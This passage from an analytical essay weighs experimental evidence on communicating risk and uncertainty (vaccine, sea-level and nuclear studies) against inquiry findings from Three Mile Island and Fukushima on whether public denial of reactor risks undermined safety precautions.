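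This seems to contradict the finding of Cvetkovich and colleagues that people who distrust the nuclear industry draw little comfort from good news about it. The results probably differ because Kerr's readers did not know who had written the message, so they could be sceptical about reactors and still judge the text on its merits. Neighbours who receive a frank leaflet from a company they have distrusted for years already have an opinion of the author.

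### Numbers, words and the unknown

An operator can be frank about the uncertainty in its estimate as well as about the danger. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, on how a warning that a statistic may be wrong affects trust. In the first, participants read about unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some of those who read about unemployment saw only the estimate of 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" about the estimate and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

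The table gives the combined results of the four experiments, as values of d compared with people who saw only the estimate.

| How the message expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Words only | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a numerical range barely reduced trust in the source, and expressing uncertainty only in words reduced it slightly. Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that people take a range as a sign of competence and a bare admission of uncertainty as a sign of ignorance. They add that people are not foolish to trust an uncertain number less, since many had probably never thought of the unemployment rate as an estimate.

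The word "estimated" had no effect, because readers did not notice that it signalled uncertainty. An operator that announces "an estimated 1 in 20,000" has therefore, in practice, told people nothing about how uncertain the figure is. Halving the width of the range raised trust slightly, and doubling it did not clearly lower trust. If that holds for reactors, the summary of Rasmussen's study would have lost little public trust by giving the uncertainty as a factor of ten, which he thought possible, instead of a factor of five.

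The researchers then repeated the test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Some saw the rate given as 3.9%, and others saw it as an estimated 3.9%, between 3.7% and 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. However, BBC readers already thought highly of the statisticians, and few people would find a possible unemployment rate of 4.1% frightening.

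Unlike unemployment figures, accident odds are about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) compared uncertainty about the present and the future in a British experiment with 2,309 people, using current and predicted deaths from COVID-19. Giving a range had little effect on trust in either case. In a larger experiment, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also read that the figure could be anywhere between 10% and 34%. This wide range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. Saying that the number was uncertain without giving a range could lower trust in both. However, the paper also cites an American experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less.

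Ranges describe how far off an estimate might be, assuming that the method behind it is sound. It is more awkward to admit that the evidence itself is poor, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in its 1979 statement on Rasmussen's study. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 6,489 British participants, who were told how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. In the first, the figure was 8 in 100. Some participants also read that the quality of the evidence was low or uncertain, because experts disagreed or data were lacking. They trusted the figure less and relied on it less when making decisions. Being told that the evidence was good did not raise trust. Participants responded to evidence of unknown quality much as they did to evidence known to be poor,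 and giving the reason did not help.

The psychologist Lauren Howe and her colleagues studied when being open about uncertainty stops helping. They gave a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults a scientist's prediction of sea-level rise over the next hundred years. One version gave only the most likely figure, about 4 feet. Another added that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. According to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read the full range. Howe adds in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that these people also considered the rise a more serious problem.

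Half the participants then read another statement, that storm surges could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways". Reading it erased the gain in trust and left the share of participants with high trust 4.9 percentage points lower than among people who had read only the single figure. The pattern did not depend on education or political party.

Another version gave the likely figure and the worst case but not the best case. It did not increase trust, and *Reacting to Predictions*, a commentary from the American Council on Science and Health, concludes that worst cases attract attention better than they build belief. This resembles Sandman's advice never to say "awful" without "unlikely". A nuclear plant operator that describes only the meltdown leaves out the best case, in which the plant runs for forty years without incident.

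The storm-surge result casts more doubt on the trust claim. An operator with a figure of 1 in 20,000 could add a range, such as 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000, and lose very little trust. Adding, as Kaplan and Garrick do, that nobody can list every way a reactor might fail would be more candid. But that admission resembles telling people that a storm surge is unpredictable, which made them trust scientists less in Howe's experiment. Even if the public already assumes that experts have missed something, as Sjöberg found, people may still trust a speaker less for confirming it.

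### When the news turns out worse than promised

None of these experiments shows what happens to trust after something goes wrong. To find out, researchers have to give people a message and then bad news.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 328 British adults in November 2020, before people knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a new vaccine on the news. In the confident version, the representative said that the vaccine was 60% effective, that there was "a very good chance" it would work for the listener, and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. In the uncertain version, the representative said that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure,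 that there might be things nobody knew yet, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. All participants then imagined that a week later they had looked up the best research and found that the vaccine was nearer to 40% effective.

Straight after the announcement, people who heard the confident version and people who heard the uncertain version trusted the representative almost equally (d = 0.01). After the bad news, trust fell sharply in both groups, but it fell further in the confident group, leaving a gap of d = 0.34. With a gap of that size, a random listener to the uncertain version would trust the representative more than a random listener to the confident one about 60% of the time. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in the confident group, although the final gap was smaller (d = 0.20) and not quite statistically significant.

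This result supports the trust claim and is more impressive than the effect size suggests. The true figure of 40% lay outside even the cautious range, so the uncertain representative was also wrong but still kept more trust. The confident representative had also conceded that the vaccine might not work for everyone, and somebody who had promised perfect protection would presumably have lost more trust.

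The experiment's uncertain version differed from the confident one in several ways, so the range, the explanation or the modest tone could each have caused the result. The experiment found no initial loss of trust from candour, but with 328 people it could not rule out a loss of about d = 0.2, which is what van der Bles and colleagues found for uncertainty expressed in words.

Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a larger experiment of the same kind with 2,165 British adults on 22 December 2020. Some participants read that a vaccine was 90% effective, and others read that 2 in 10,000 people would suffer a serious side effect, most often Bell's palsy, which paralyses the muscles on one side of the face. Within each group, some saw only that estimate, some also saw a range (83% to 97% for effectiveness, or 1 to 6 in 10,000 for side effects), and some saw the range with an explanation of why it was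 necessary. After answering questions about themselves, many participants read an update in which the manufacturer's figure had moved to the worse end of the range, either 83% effectiveness or 6 side effects in 10,000.

At the first stage, the range did not make people less willing to take the vaccine. The only drawback was that people who read the range for side effects with an explanation thought the vaccine slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers point out that the explanation mentioned side effects that might appear later, so people may have been reacting to this new danger.

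After the update, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were significantly more willing to be vaccinated than those who had seen only the single estimate. The result for side effects was similar but not quite significant. Seeing a range did little to protect people's opinion of how effective or safe the vaccine was. The groups differed most clearly in how much the update surprised them. The table shows the share of each group who said the update was about what they had expected.

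| What people had read first | Effectiveness cut from 90% to 83% | Side effects up from 2 to 6 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A single estimate | 11% | 36% |
| An estimate and a range | 30% | 46% |
| An estimate, a range and an explanation | 32% | 48% |

Most people who had seen a range for effectiveness were still disappointed, but nearly three times as many accepted the news calmly as among those who had not seen one. That supports the idea behind the trust claim, that a warning works by changing what people expect. However, Stedtnitz and colleagues measured belief in the figures and willingness to act on them, not trust in whoever supplied them. Batteux's study, with 328 people, is therefore the best experimental test of the trust claim among these studies.

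The side effects column shows something closer to a tail risk, and the range made less difference there. The rate of serious harm had tripled from 2 to 6 in 10,000, yet more than a third of the people who had seen only the original estimate said the new rate was about what they expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that the two rates may have sounded much the same. A rate of 6 in 10,000 is 12 times Rasmussen's yearly odds of a meltdown, so revising those odds from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 would probably make even less impression.

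Batteux and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which a forecast went wrong. People who learned of a terrorist attack and then saw the forecasts found forecasters who had admitted uncertainty more credible and less to blame. Investors lost trust in overconfident financial forecasters, though they did not withdraw their money. The third example, from geology, concerned unlikely events that did occur, and it most resembles a reactor accident. In that case, the researchers found no evidence that uncertain forecasts lost less credibility than certain ones.

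### Very small odds

Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor, in *The unlikelihood effect* (2023), found that people judge an outcome less likely once they learn the separate odds of the ways it could come about. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a meltdown is 5 in 100,000, made up of 2 in 100,000 from floods, 2 from power failures and 1 from burst pipes. The smaller numbers seem to lower people's impression of the overall chance. Karmarkar and Kupor found this even when they told people the total. Adding another unlikely pathway could therefore make an outcome seem less probable although it had become more probable.

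If the effect holds for odds as small as those of a reactor accident, an operator that published the full list of pathways in its probabilistic risk assessment would leave people less worried than if it published only the total, even though they would have more information. That would count against the public-support claim, because residents need the same list to see why the plant should have a flood wall. Other researchers have found that describing the causes of an event makes it seem more likely, so the outcome may depend on whether people imagine the flood or read its odds.

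In another set of experiments, reported in *Crying wolf*, Lucius Caviola, Matthew Coleman and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to warn about unlikely dangers that would affect a whole society. On a seven-point scale, willingness averaged 4.56 when the warning would carry the person's name and 5.25 when it would be anonymous. The reason seems to be fear of blame. If the danger never arrives, as is usual with a tail risk, the person who raised it looks like an alarmist who wasted everyone's money.

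The fear of losing trust over a false alarm may be exaggerated, since an openly announced false alarm raised trust in White and Eiser's study. But an engineer who says that a sea wall is too low may look wrong for an entire career. Whatever the public thinks, the engineer also has to worry about colleagues and managers, who are paying for the wall.

These results bear only indirectly on the organisational claim. If employees keep quiet about unlikely dangers unless they can stay anonymous, an institution can lose information without anybody ordering a cover-up. But the organisational claim depends on public denial making the silence worse, and the experiments do not show that it does.

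### From vaccines to reactors

The vaccine experiments transfer best on the narrow question of whether mentioning a risk immediately destroys trust. Across different countries and topics, trust in the speaker hardly fell when the risk or uncertainty came with numbers, and in the experiments by Petersen's and Kerr's teams it rose. These results are a fair answer to managers who believe that any frank statement will be a disaster, but a weaker one to managers who worry about acceptance, since both teams found that the franker message led to less acceptance.

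The experiments apply less well to the period after an accident. Their bad news was a vaccine that worked less well than hoped, or a few more cases of a facial paralysis that is usually temporary, and nobody had to leave home. Participants heard it a few minutes after the original promise, so they could easily remember what the official had said, whereas a reactor's neighbours may have heard the warning twenty years before the accident. There were also no angry relatives, lawyers or campaigners to remind participants of the official's words or dispute them. A disaster might make a past denial look far worse than it did in Batteux's experiment, or make people so angry that they gave an operator no credit for having warned them.

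Batteux's uncertain official said that the vaccine might be only 50% effective, which was close to the actual result. By contrast, an operator that puts the odds of an accident somewhere between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2,000 is honest about the numbers, but both figures sound like "never", and neither prepares people for a meltdown. To get the same protection, the operator would probably have to describe the meltdown itself. The experiments on ranges, which had the most reassuring results, did not test that kind of statement.

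Admitting uncertainty is less likely to protect trust when the possible failure is rare. Estimates of a new vaccine's effectiveness often change, so an official who admits uncertainty about them has a good chance of benefiting soon. Suppose that candour prevents a trust loss of d = 0.34 after a failure, as in Batteux's experiment, and that trust matters equally before and after. If the failure has a 50% chance of happening, candour is worthwhile as long as it lowers initial trust by less than 0.17. For a single reactor with a 1 in 670 chance of a severe accident over 30 years, the initial loss would have to be less than 0.34 ÷ 670, or about 0.0005. An experiment would need about 60 million people in each group to detect a loss that small.

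For all the world's reactors together, which have a 48% chance of an accident, the permissible loss of trust rises to about 0.16. An experiment with 600 people in each group could detect a loss of that size. Experiments of ordinary size can therefore help an industry judge whether frankness is worthwhile, provided that an accident at one plant damages trust in all of them, but they cannot do this for a single operator. The calculation also treats trust as equally valuable at all times, though it is probably much more valuable when people have to decide whether to follow an evacuation order.

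The experiments provide little evidence on the public-support claim. Vaccine studies test whether people will accept a protective measure that has risks of its own. Kerr's nuclear experiment measured whether people wanted a new plant, not whether they would pay for a safer one. The nearest evidence is Howe's finding that people who read the full range of possible sea-level rise took the problem more seriously. But that doesn't show they would vote for a tax to address it, and the scientists in Howe's study, unlike a plant operator, were not responsible for the hazard. A more direct test would give people living near a plant either a reassurance or an acknowledgement of risk from its operator, then ask them to choose between a cheaper electricity bill and a second set of backup pumps.

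Experiments cannot test how denying a risk affects the organisation that denies it. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to read a denial, but they cannot randomly assign companies to issue one for thirty years and then check whether they neglected precautions such as raising sea walls. Researchers have to piece together these effects from internal records and testimony, which usually become public only when investigators demand them after an accident.

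## What inquiries found after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Investigators obtained such records after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Both sets bear on the organisational claim, that publicly denying a risk hampers private efforts to reduce it. Staff may come to believe the denial and stop looking for the danger, or some may doubt it but be unable to act because any visible precaution would contradict what the company has told its neighbours.

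### The belief in safety at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a fault in the cooling system shut down the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed, and the reactor lost water for more than two hours. Another instrument led them to think the reactor held too much water, so they sharply reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. About half the core melted.

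President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the accident would have been a minor incident if the staff had left the emergency cooling on. It blamed people and institutions much more than equipment. The commission wrote that after nuclear plants had run for years without hurting any member of the public, the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". It thought this explained why nobody had taken many of the steps that could have prevented the accident.

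The safety record of American power reactors did not justify a firm belief that they were safe. They had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. Even at one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, the rate that Rose and Sweeting later calculated, the country had about a 90% chance of getting through that period without one. But the commission traced the belief to those quiet years, not to the industry's publicity. By its account, the companies reassured the public because they were already confident, which is not the explanation that would support the organisational claim.

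A few people in the industry were less sure. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there had also cut the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% power and was not damaged. Bert Dunn, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, wrote in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power might well have uncovered the core, and urged the company to send operators clearer instructions. Another department raised a technical question about his advice that nobody settled, and the company sent the instructions only after the Three Mile Island accident.

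The company could have sent the instructions Dunn recommended in a letter to a handful of control rooms, without admitting anything in public. The lost warning is therefore poor evidence that denying a risk in public keeps a company from reducing it in private. A company less confident in its reactors might have answered Dunn sooner, but slow organizations also lose memos about dangers everyone recognizes.

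### Evacuation plans before and after 1979

An evacuation plan can't be kept private, because residents have to know about it. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated Three Mile Island, found that emergency planning had been a low priority for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor, partly because officials trusted the safeguards built into reactors and partly because they wanted to avoid raising public concern about nuclear safety.

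Before the Three Mile Island accident, the regulator reviewed state emergency plans only if states asked, and Pennsylvania had no approved plan. People living near nuclear sites knew little about the hazards or how to avoid radiation, and some operators had discouraged attempts to tell them. The counties around Three Mile Island had prepared to evacuate people within five miles. On the third day of the accident, federal officials began to discuss evacuating people within ten miles, and then twenty. The twenty-mile area held about 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison, and local officials had to write a plan for it over a weekend.

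During the Three Mile Island accident, Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. Little radiation was released, and the Kemeny Commission concluded that the main harm to health was mental stress, so the lack of emergency plans probably caused no deaths.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had been reviewing emergency plans when the accident happened. It proposed that new nuclear plants should start up only where state and local plans contained every element that the regulator considered essential. A paper for Hendrie's commission described this as the only controversial item among the most important recommendations. It gave arguments for accepting the proposal, including that doing so would show the public that the commission took emergency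 planning seriously. The regulator had once feared that planning would alarm people, but its staff now expected planning to reassure them.

In August 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made emergency plans a condition of an operating licence. Every plant had to have a plan for evacuating or sheltering people within about ten miles and another for protecting food and water within about fifty. Operators had to install sirens, hold regular exercises with local authorities and send residents information every year, which in effect made them acknowledge the small risk of a catastrophic accident.

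The rule also let local governments stop a plant by refusing to plan. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that people could not evacuate Long Island safely and refused to help plan for the nearly finished Shoreham plant. New York's governor backed the county. The plant's owner finished it, at a cost of more than $5 billion, but agreed in 1989 to close it. It had never sold power commercially. Managers who fear that admitting a risk will help a plant's opponents can point to Shoreham. Supporters of the rule can reply that the county had asked a fair question about a crowded island with few bridges, and that it would have been better to ask it before construction began.

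### What the company told people during the accident

On the first morning of the Three Mile Island accident, the operator, Metropolitan Edison, announced that the reactor had shut down "as prescribed" and would be out of service for about a week, but it never ran again. The company also said it had detected no significant radiation outside the plant and expected none. When state officials found some, Lieutenant Governor William Scranton told reporters that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe".

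Peter Sandman covered the Three Mile Island accident as a journalist and then worked for the Kemeny Commission. In his account, hardly anyone at the plant's operator told outright lies. Nobody knew how bad things were, and the company chose the most hopeful reading of what it did know. As the news got worse, it had to keep correcting itself. Sandman advises erring on the alarming side at the start, so that later announcements are more likely to be good news. The Kemeny Commission similarly found confusion and disagreement among officials rather than a systematic cover-up.

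Part of the confusion came from the staff's belief that the plant was safe. Early that morning some instruments in the core showed more than 2,000°F, but staff discounted them because others gave implausibly low readings. In the afternoon a burst of burning hydrogen caused a jump in pressure in the containment building, and most of those in charge did not understand what it meant until two days later. People who had thought seriously about a melted core might have recognised one sooner. This supports the idea that belief in safety, in this case the engineers' belief, made the accident worse.

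On the third day President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as the main spokesman. Denton spoke plainly, admitted what he didn't know, and quickly became the person reporters and the governor believed. This fits the claim about trust, although Denton also had the advantage of not working for the company that ran the reactor.

### How plant tours fed the safety myth

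The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) produced a much longer account of its own failings. Its first internal report on Fukushima, in June 2012, drew accusations of self-justification, so in September it set up a task force to find organisational as well as technical causes. For TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), the task force used root-cause analysis, asking why each failure happened until the answers reached habits and motives. It grouped the answers under safety awareness, technical ability and skill in dialogue.

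On paper, TEPCO's policy for talking to visitors was fairly frank. It described nuclear power as dangerous and therefore something the company had to control. Staff had a script, but TEPCO chose not to volunteer specific risks, so visitors heard that the company had taken many precautions and the plants were generally safe. In 2001 the Japanese power companies ran a campaign to bring a million people to nuclear plants, and TEPCO drafted employees from other departments to help. Some of them later said they regretted telling visitors the plants were absolutely safe.

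TEPCO infers that these visits gradually created the safety myth. That is a guess about public opinion, and it probably understates the company's role, since government and industry had been promoting the idea for decades. The tours are better evidence of how reassurance turns into denial. The official message left out the remaining risk, and once enough people with no nuclear training were repeating it, some of them treated the risk as zero and said "absolutely safe" without any manager having to order it.

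TEPCO's engineers did not entirely believe the myth. Following a government request in 1992, the company fitted its plants between 1994 and 2002 with equipment for severe accidents, including vents to relieve pressure in the containment and connections that let neighbouring reactors share emergency diesel generators. The company was therefore preparing for accidents beyond what its plants were designed to withstand while its tour guides told the public that the plants were safe, which contradicts the strongest form of the organisational claim. After 2002 the work stopped for nearly ten years.

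### Keeping precautions voluntary

The severe-accident measures of the 1990s were voluntary, and the Federation of Electric Power Companies, to which TEPCO belonged, strongly opposed the government's idea of making them a legal requirement. According to TEPCO, the companies opposed it because they expected regulators to demand measures that cost more than they were worth, lacked the skill to argue the point in an open forum, saw no need to tell society about the risks, and were afraid of losing in court.

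Residents near the Ikata plant, which belonged to another company, had sued in the 1970s to cancel its licence. Japan's Supreme Court rejected their case in 1992, but it held that judges should ask whether the original safety review had serious flaws in light of current science. The ruling gave the companies a reason to fear any new rule. If the government now required protection against a severe accident, residents could argue that it had licensed the older plants without adequate protection.

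The fear of lawsuits is the most direct example of public reassurance blocking mitigation. A legal duty to mitigate would have exposed every company to inspection and made it harder to let the work lapse in 2002. The companies resisted it partly because it would have contradicted what they had told a court. But a lawyer might have given the same advice to a company that had never run a public tour. The companies were constrained by their legal position, and the publicity was only one expression of it.

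In November 2010, four months before the Fukushima accident, TEPCO's nuclear risk committee considered what a severe accident could mean for the company. It listed the possibility that the government would start regulating such accidents, which might require expensive equipment and changes to existing reactors and revive a lawsuit, but not the possibility that a severe accident would happen. The company-wide risk committee received this scenario in February 2011 and did not discuss a nuclear disaster either.

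The 2010 committee paper is some of the best evidence in the case because it predates the accident, so TEPCO cannot have tailored it to appear remorseful in 2013.

### The 15.7-metre calculation

When TEPCO applied to build Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s, it planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a wave from Chile had reached nearby in 1960. In 2002 a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers increased the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, and TEPCO raised its pumps and made buildings more watertight. The method assumed that no large tsunami would start in the ocean trench directly off Fukushima, because none was on record.

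In July 2002 a government panel of earthquake researchers said that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench. TEPCO did not work out what that would mean until 2008, when its engineers modelled a historical tsunami from further north as if it had started in the trench off Fukushima. They calculated a height of 15.7 metres, and the main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea.

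TEPCO managers discussed the calculated tsunami height of 15.7 metres in June and July 2008. A sea wall would cost several tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars. The managers doubted the calculation and in June 2009 asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study it. In August 2010 a manager worried about further delay had a working group set up to study countermeasures. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami flooded the site to about that height.

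The calculation assumed an earthquake that nobody had observed in that place, which gave some reason to doubt it, but reliable records of tsunamis on that coast went back only about 400 years. A tsunami that strikes on average once in 1,000 years has a 67% chance (exp(−0.4)) of being absent from a 400-year record, yet it would be 20 times as frequent as a core melt at Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year. TEPCO's safety engineers generally ignored only events rarer than once in a million years. The TEPCO task force criticises them for never asking the tsunami specialists how a 400-year record could meet that standard.

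TEPCO told neither the public nor the towns around the plant about the estimated 15.7-metre wave, although it had an official whose job was to consider risks as a resident would. It had recently given that official more authority because of an earlier mistake. In 2003 TEPCO had concluded that seven faults under the sea near its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant might be active, but it told only the regulator because it saw no danger. After an earthquake struck there in 2007, residents learned that TEPCO had known about the fault, which by the company's own account "bred enormous mistrust". TEPCO strengthened the official's role in response but left the limits of the new authority vague. Six months later the official attended the meetings about the wave, but this had no effect.

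TEPCO says it did not announce the risk because it expected that people would demand measures to protect the plant perfectly, and that it would have to shut the reactors until the work was finished. Nobody announced the risk, so this expectation was never tested.

### From "already safe" to "no upgrade can be explained"

TEPCO's task force drew a diagram of the company's reasoning, which it called a negative spiral. At the core of the spiral, the company assumed that its plants were already safe and that upgrades were therefore unnecessary, so managers put money and attention into keeping the reactors running for as much of the year as possible. Anyone who proposed an upgrade had to explain why a safe plant needed one. The explanation would amount to admitting that the plant had been unsafe, and the company did not know how to tell people that a reactor could keep running while it waited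 for improvements. So the upgrade did not go ahead, and the company went on calling the plants safe.

An earlier version, TEPCO's *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012), states more bluntly that managers thought recognising the need for severe-accident measures would make it difficult to explain that the plant was "completely safe".

An example with invented figures shows how the loop can stop a company from taking a cheap precaution. Suppose that watertight doors cost ¥1 billion and would prevent a flood from causing a disaster that costs ¥10 trillion. If managers put the chance of the flood at 1 in 100,000 a year, the doors prevent an expected loss of ¥2 billion over 20 years, so they are worth buying. But suppose the managers also see a one-in-ten chance that announcing the doors will lead to demands that close the plant for a year,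 at a cost of ¥100 billion. That adds ¥10 billion to the expected cost of the doors, and they no longer look worthwhile. If the company had always told its neighbours that it would keep finding things to improve, the chance of a closure might be one in 200. That would add only ¥0.5 billion, and the company would still buy the doors.

The managers' low estimate of the danger also matters. If they had put the chance of the flood at 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss over 20 years would have been about ¥200 billion, and the doors would have been worth buying even if installing them led to the plant closing for a year. Fear of public reaction therefore stops a precaution mainly when managers also think the hazard is very unlikely.

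A second weakness is that TEPCO could have bought spare batteries or fitted a better door on a battery room without anyone outside the plant noticing. The loop explains why TEPCO did not build a sea wall, which everyone would have seen, much better than it explains why it did not buy batteries. TEPCO gives another reason for not waterproofing the battery rooms. It ranked projects partly by whether they would prevent a long shutdown. Repairing a cracked component inside a reactor could cost tens of billions of yen and still pay for itself by keeping the plant running, while waterproofing a battery room did not increase output.

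The table lists the main opportunities TEPCO thinks it missed and its reasons for missing them. The last column is a judgement, based on those reasons, of how much the company's public position contributed.

| Missed opportunity | Reasons TEPCO gives | Contribution of the public position |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to prepare for severe accidents | Fear of lawsuits, cost, no felt need to disclose risks | Large |
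| Flood at the French plant Le Blayais, 1999 | Belief that a long power loss was very unlikely, cost, workload, fear of losing the licence or a long shutdown | Some |
| Loss of all power at Maanshan in Taiwan, 2001 | Confidence in its own maintenance | Little |
| American emergency measures after September 2001 | Staff did not notice them, belief that terrorism would not happen in Japan | None visible |
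| Tsunami calculation, 2008 | Doubts about the method, cost, fear of demands for perfect protection and a shutdown | Some |
| Waterproof battery rooms | No benefit to output | None visible |

TEPCO's response to foreign accidents also shows a failure of analysis that has little to do with publicity. When water got over the defences at Le Blayais and flooded three buildings, TEPCO's reviewers asked what had caused the flood and checked that Japanese designs allowed for severe waves. They did not ask how flooding from any cause would affect a reactor's power supply. They treated the Maanshan accident the same way, and the regulator accepted their conclusion that good maintenance made a similar accident unlikely.

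### Three Japanese inquiries

Three other inquiries reported in 2012. All three criticise the safety myth and conclude that TEPCO and the regulators had prepared badly for an accident they should have taken seriously. They differ on what caused these failings.

The parliamentary inquiry (NAIIC) had legal powers to obtain evidence and interviewed 1,167 people. Its chairman, the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called Fukushima a "profoundly manmade disaster". The inquiry's main charge was regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it. Japan's regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it depended on the companies for expertise. For example, in 1993 a government safety panel was considering whether plants should have to prepare for a long loss of power, and it asked the companies to write the justification for not requiring this.

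TEPCO says its staff asked the Japanese regulator in 2009 about American measures against aircraft attacks and learned nothing. According to NAIIC, American officials had already briefed the regulator on these measures, but the regulator had not passed the information on. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had known about the measures and acted on them. Neither account covers what the companies told the public.

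In the English edition of the Fukushima commission's report, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, traced the disaster to Japanese habits such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority. Critics objected that blaming a culture excuses individuals. The Kemeny Commission's findings also give reason to doubt his explanation, because it had found much the same belief that plants were safe, and a regulator too close to the industry, in the United States.

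The government's inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, interviewed 772 people under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura and put more weight on technical limits. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) attributes the neglect of outside hazards mostly to method. Japanese engineers had a usable probabilistic risk assessment for earthquakes but not for tsunamis, and both they and the regulators were busy rechecking every plant against new earthquake rules. This fits TEPCO's account that its safety department did not think it could justify large spending inside the company without reliable odds. On this explanation, an organisation could neglect the tsunami risk without anyone being dishonest if it acted only on risks it could calculate.

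The committee distinguished two meanings of "beyond assumptions", a phrase Japanese officials used constantly after the accident. It can describe an event that no one could have predicted, or one that falls outside the limits planners set because they lacked the resources to prepare for everything. The committee placed the tsunami in the second group. It accepted that the government's way of setting those limits had been reasonable up to a point, but criticised officials for failing to revise them as earthquake research advanced.

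Hatamura, the committee's chairman, came closest to the organisational claim in his closing remarks. He warned that trying to eliminate risk completely tends to produce a safety myth that rules out unlikely dangers, and that serious risks stay hidden "behind the veil of safety" unless people can acknowledge risks and discuss them directly. But this was his own reflection, and the committee's list of reasons for the missing tsunami measures does not include fear of the public.

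The private inquiry, organised by the journalist Yoichi Funabashi and chaired by the scientist Koichi Kitazawa, made the safety myth its main theme. It had no legal powers, and TEPCO's senior managers declined to be interviewed. Funabashi and Kitazawa described how Niigata prefecture, where the 2007 earthquake had hit the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, planned a drill in 2010 for a simultaneous earthquake and nuclear accident. The national regulator advised against it, saying it would cause "unnecessary anxiety and misunderstanding". The prefecture rehearsed for a nuclear accident in heavy snow instead.

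In 2006, Japan considered adopting an international standard under which people closest to a nuclear plant leave as soon as a serious accident begins, before any radioactive release. The Investigation Committee records only that the proposal was dropped after discussions between two government bodies. Documents made public in 2012 showed that the regulator had objected that the change would make people uneasy about nuclear power. The existing plans covered 8 to 10 kilometres around each plant, but in March 2011 the government evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres of Fukushima Daiichi.

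These two episodes are the strongest support in the Japanese record for the organisational claim. Someone had proposed specific, inexpensive measures, and officials opposed them because they would alarm the public. The episodes closely match what the Kemeny Commission found about American emergency planning before 1979. In both countries, concern about public opinion did the most damage to measures that needed the public to take part.

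### How far to believe TEPCO

TEPCO had reasons to sound sorry. The government had taken control of the company in 2012 to keep it solvent, outsiders had dismissed its first report, and it wanted permission to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Confessing thoroughly was the obvious way to regain some credibility. The confession also ended with a plan that TEPCO could carry out, which included training for executives and a new staff of "risk communicators".

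TEPCO's explanation that its managers kept quiet because they feared "excessive" demands makes them look better than if they had kept quiet to save money. It also shifts part of the blame to neighbours by implying they were unreasonable. But much of what TEPCO admitted was against its interest, because thousands of evacuees were suing it and its statements about lawsuits, costs and the 2008 calculation were useful to them.

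In 2013, TEPCO apologised for not announcing until 24 May 2011 that reactor cores at Fukushima had melted. It attributed the delay to misreading the situation, a lack of eagerness to release information and the time it took to coordinate with other organisations. In 2016, the company admitted that its own manual contained a definition of a meltdown that would have let it announce one within days. A panel it had commissioned then found that its president had told staff not to use the term. The 2013 explanation had therefore left out at least one embarrassing reason for the delay.

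With hindsight, every memo about tsunamis looks like a missed warning. TEPCO's files presumably also contained calculations of disasters that have not happened. Japanese courts have been more cautious than the inquiries. They acquitted the executives charged with negligence. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees, because the real tsunami was larger than the predicted one and came from a different direction, so a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped it. TEPCO itself claims only that waterproof battery rooms and backup power might have reduced the damage somewhat.

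### Plants that did prepare

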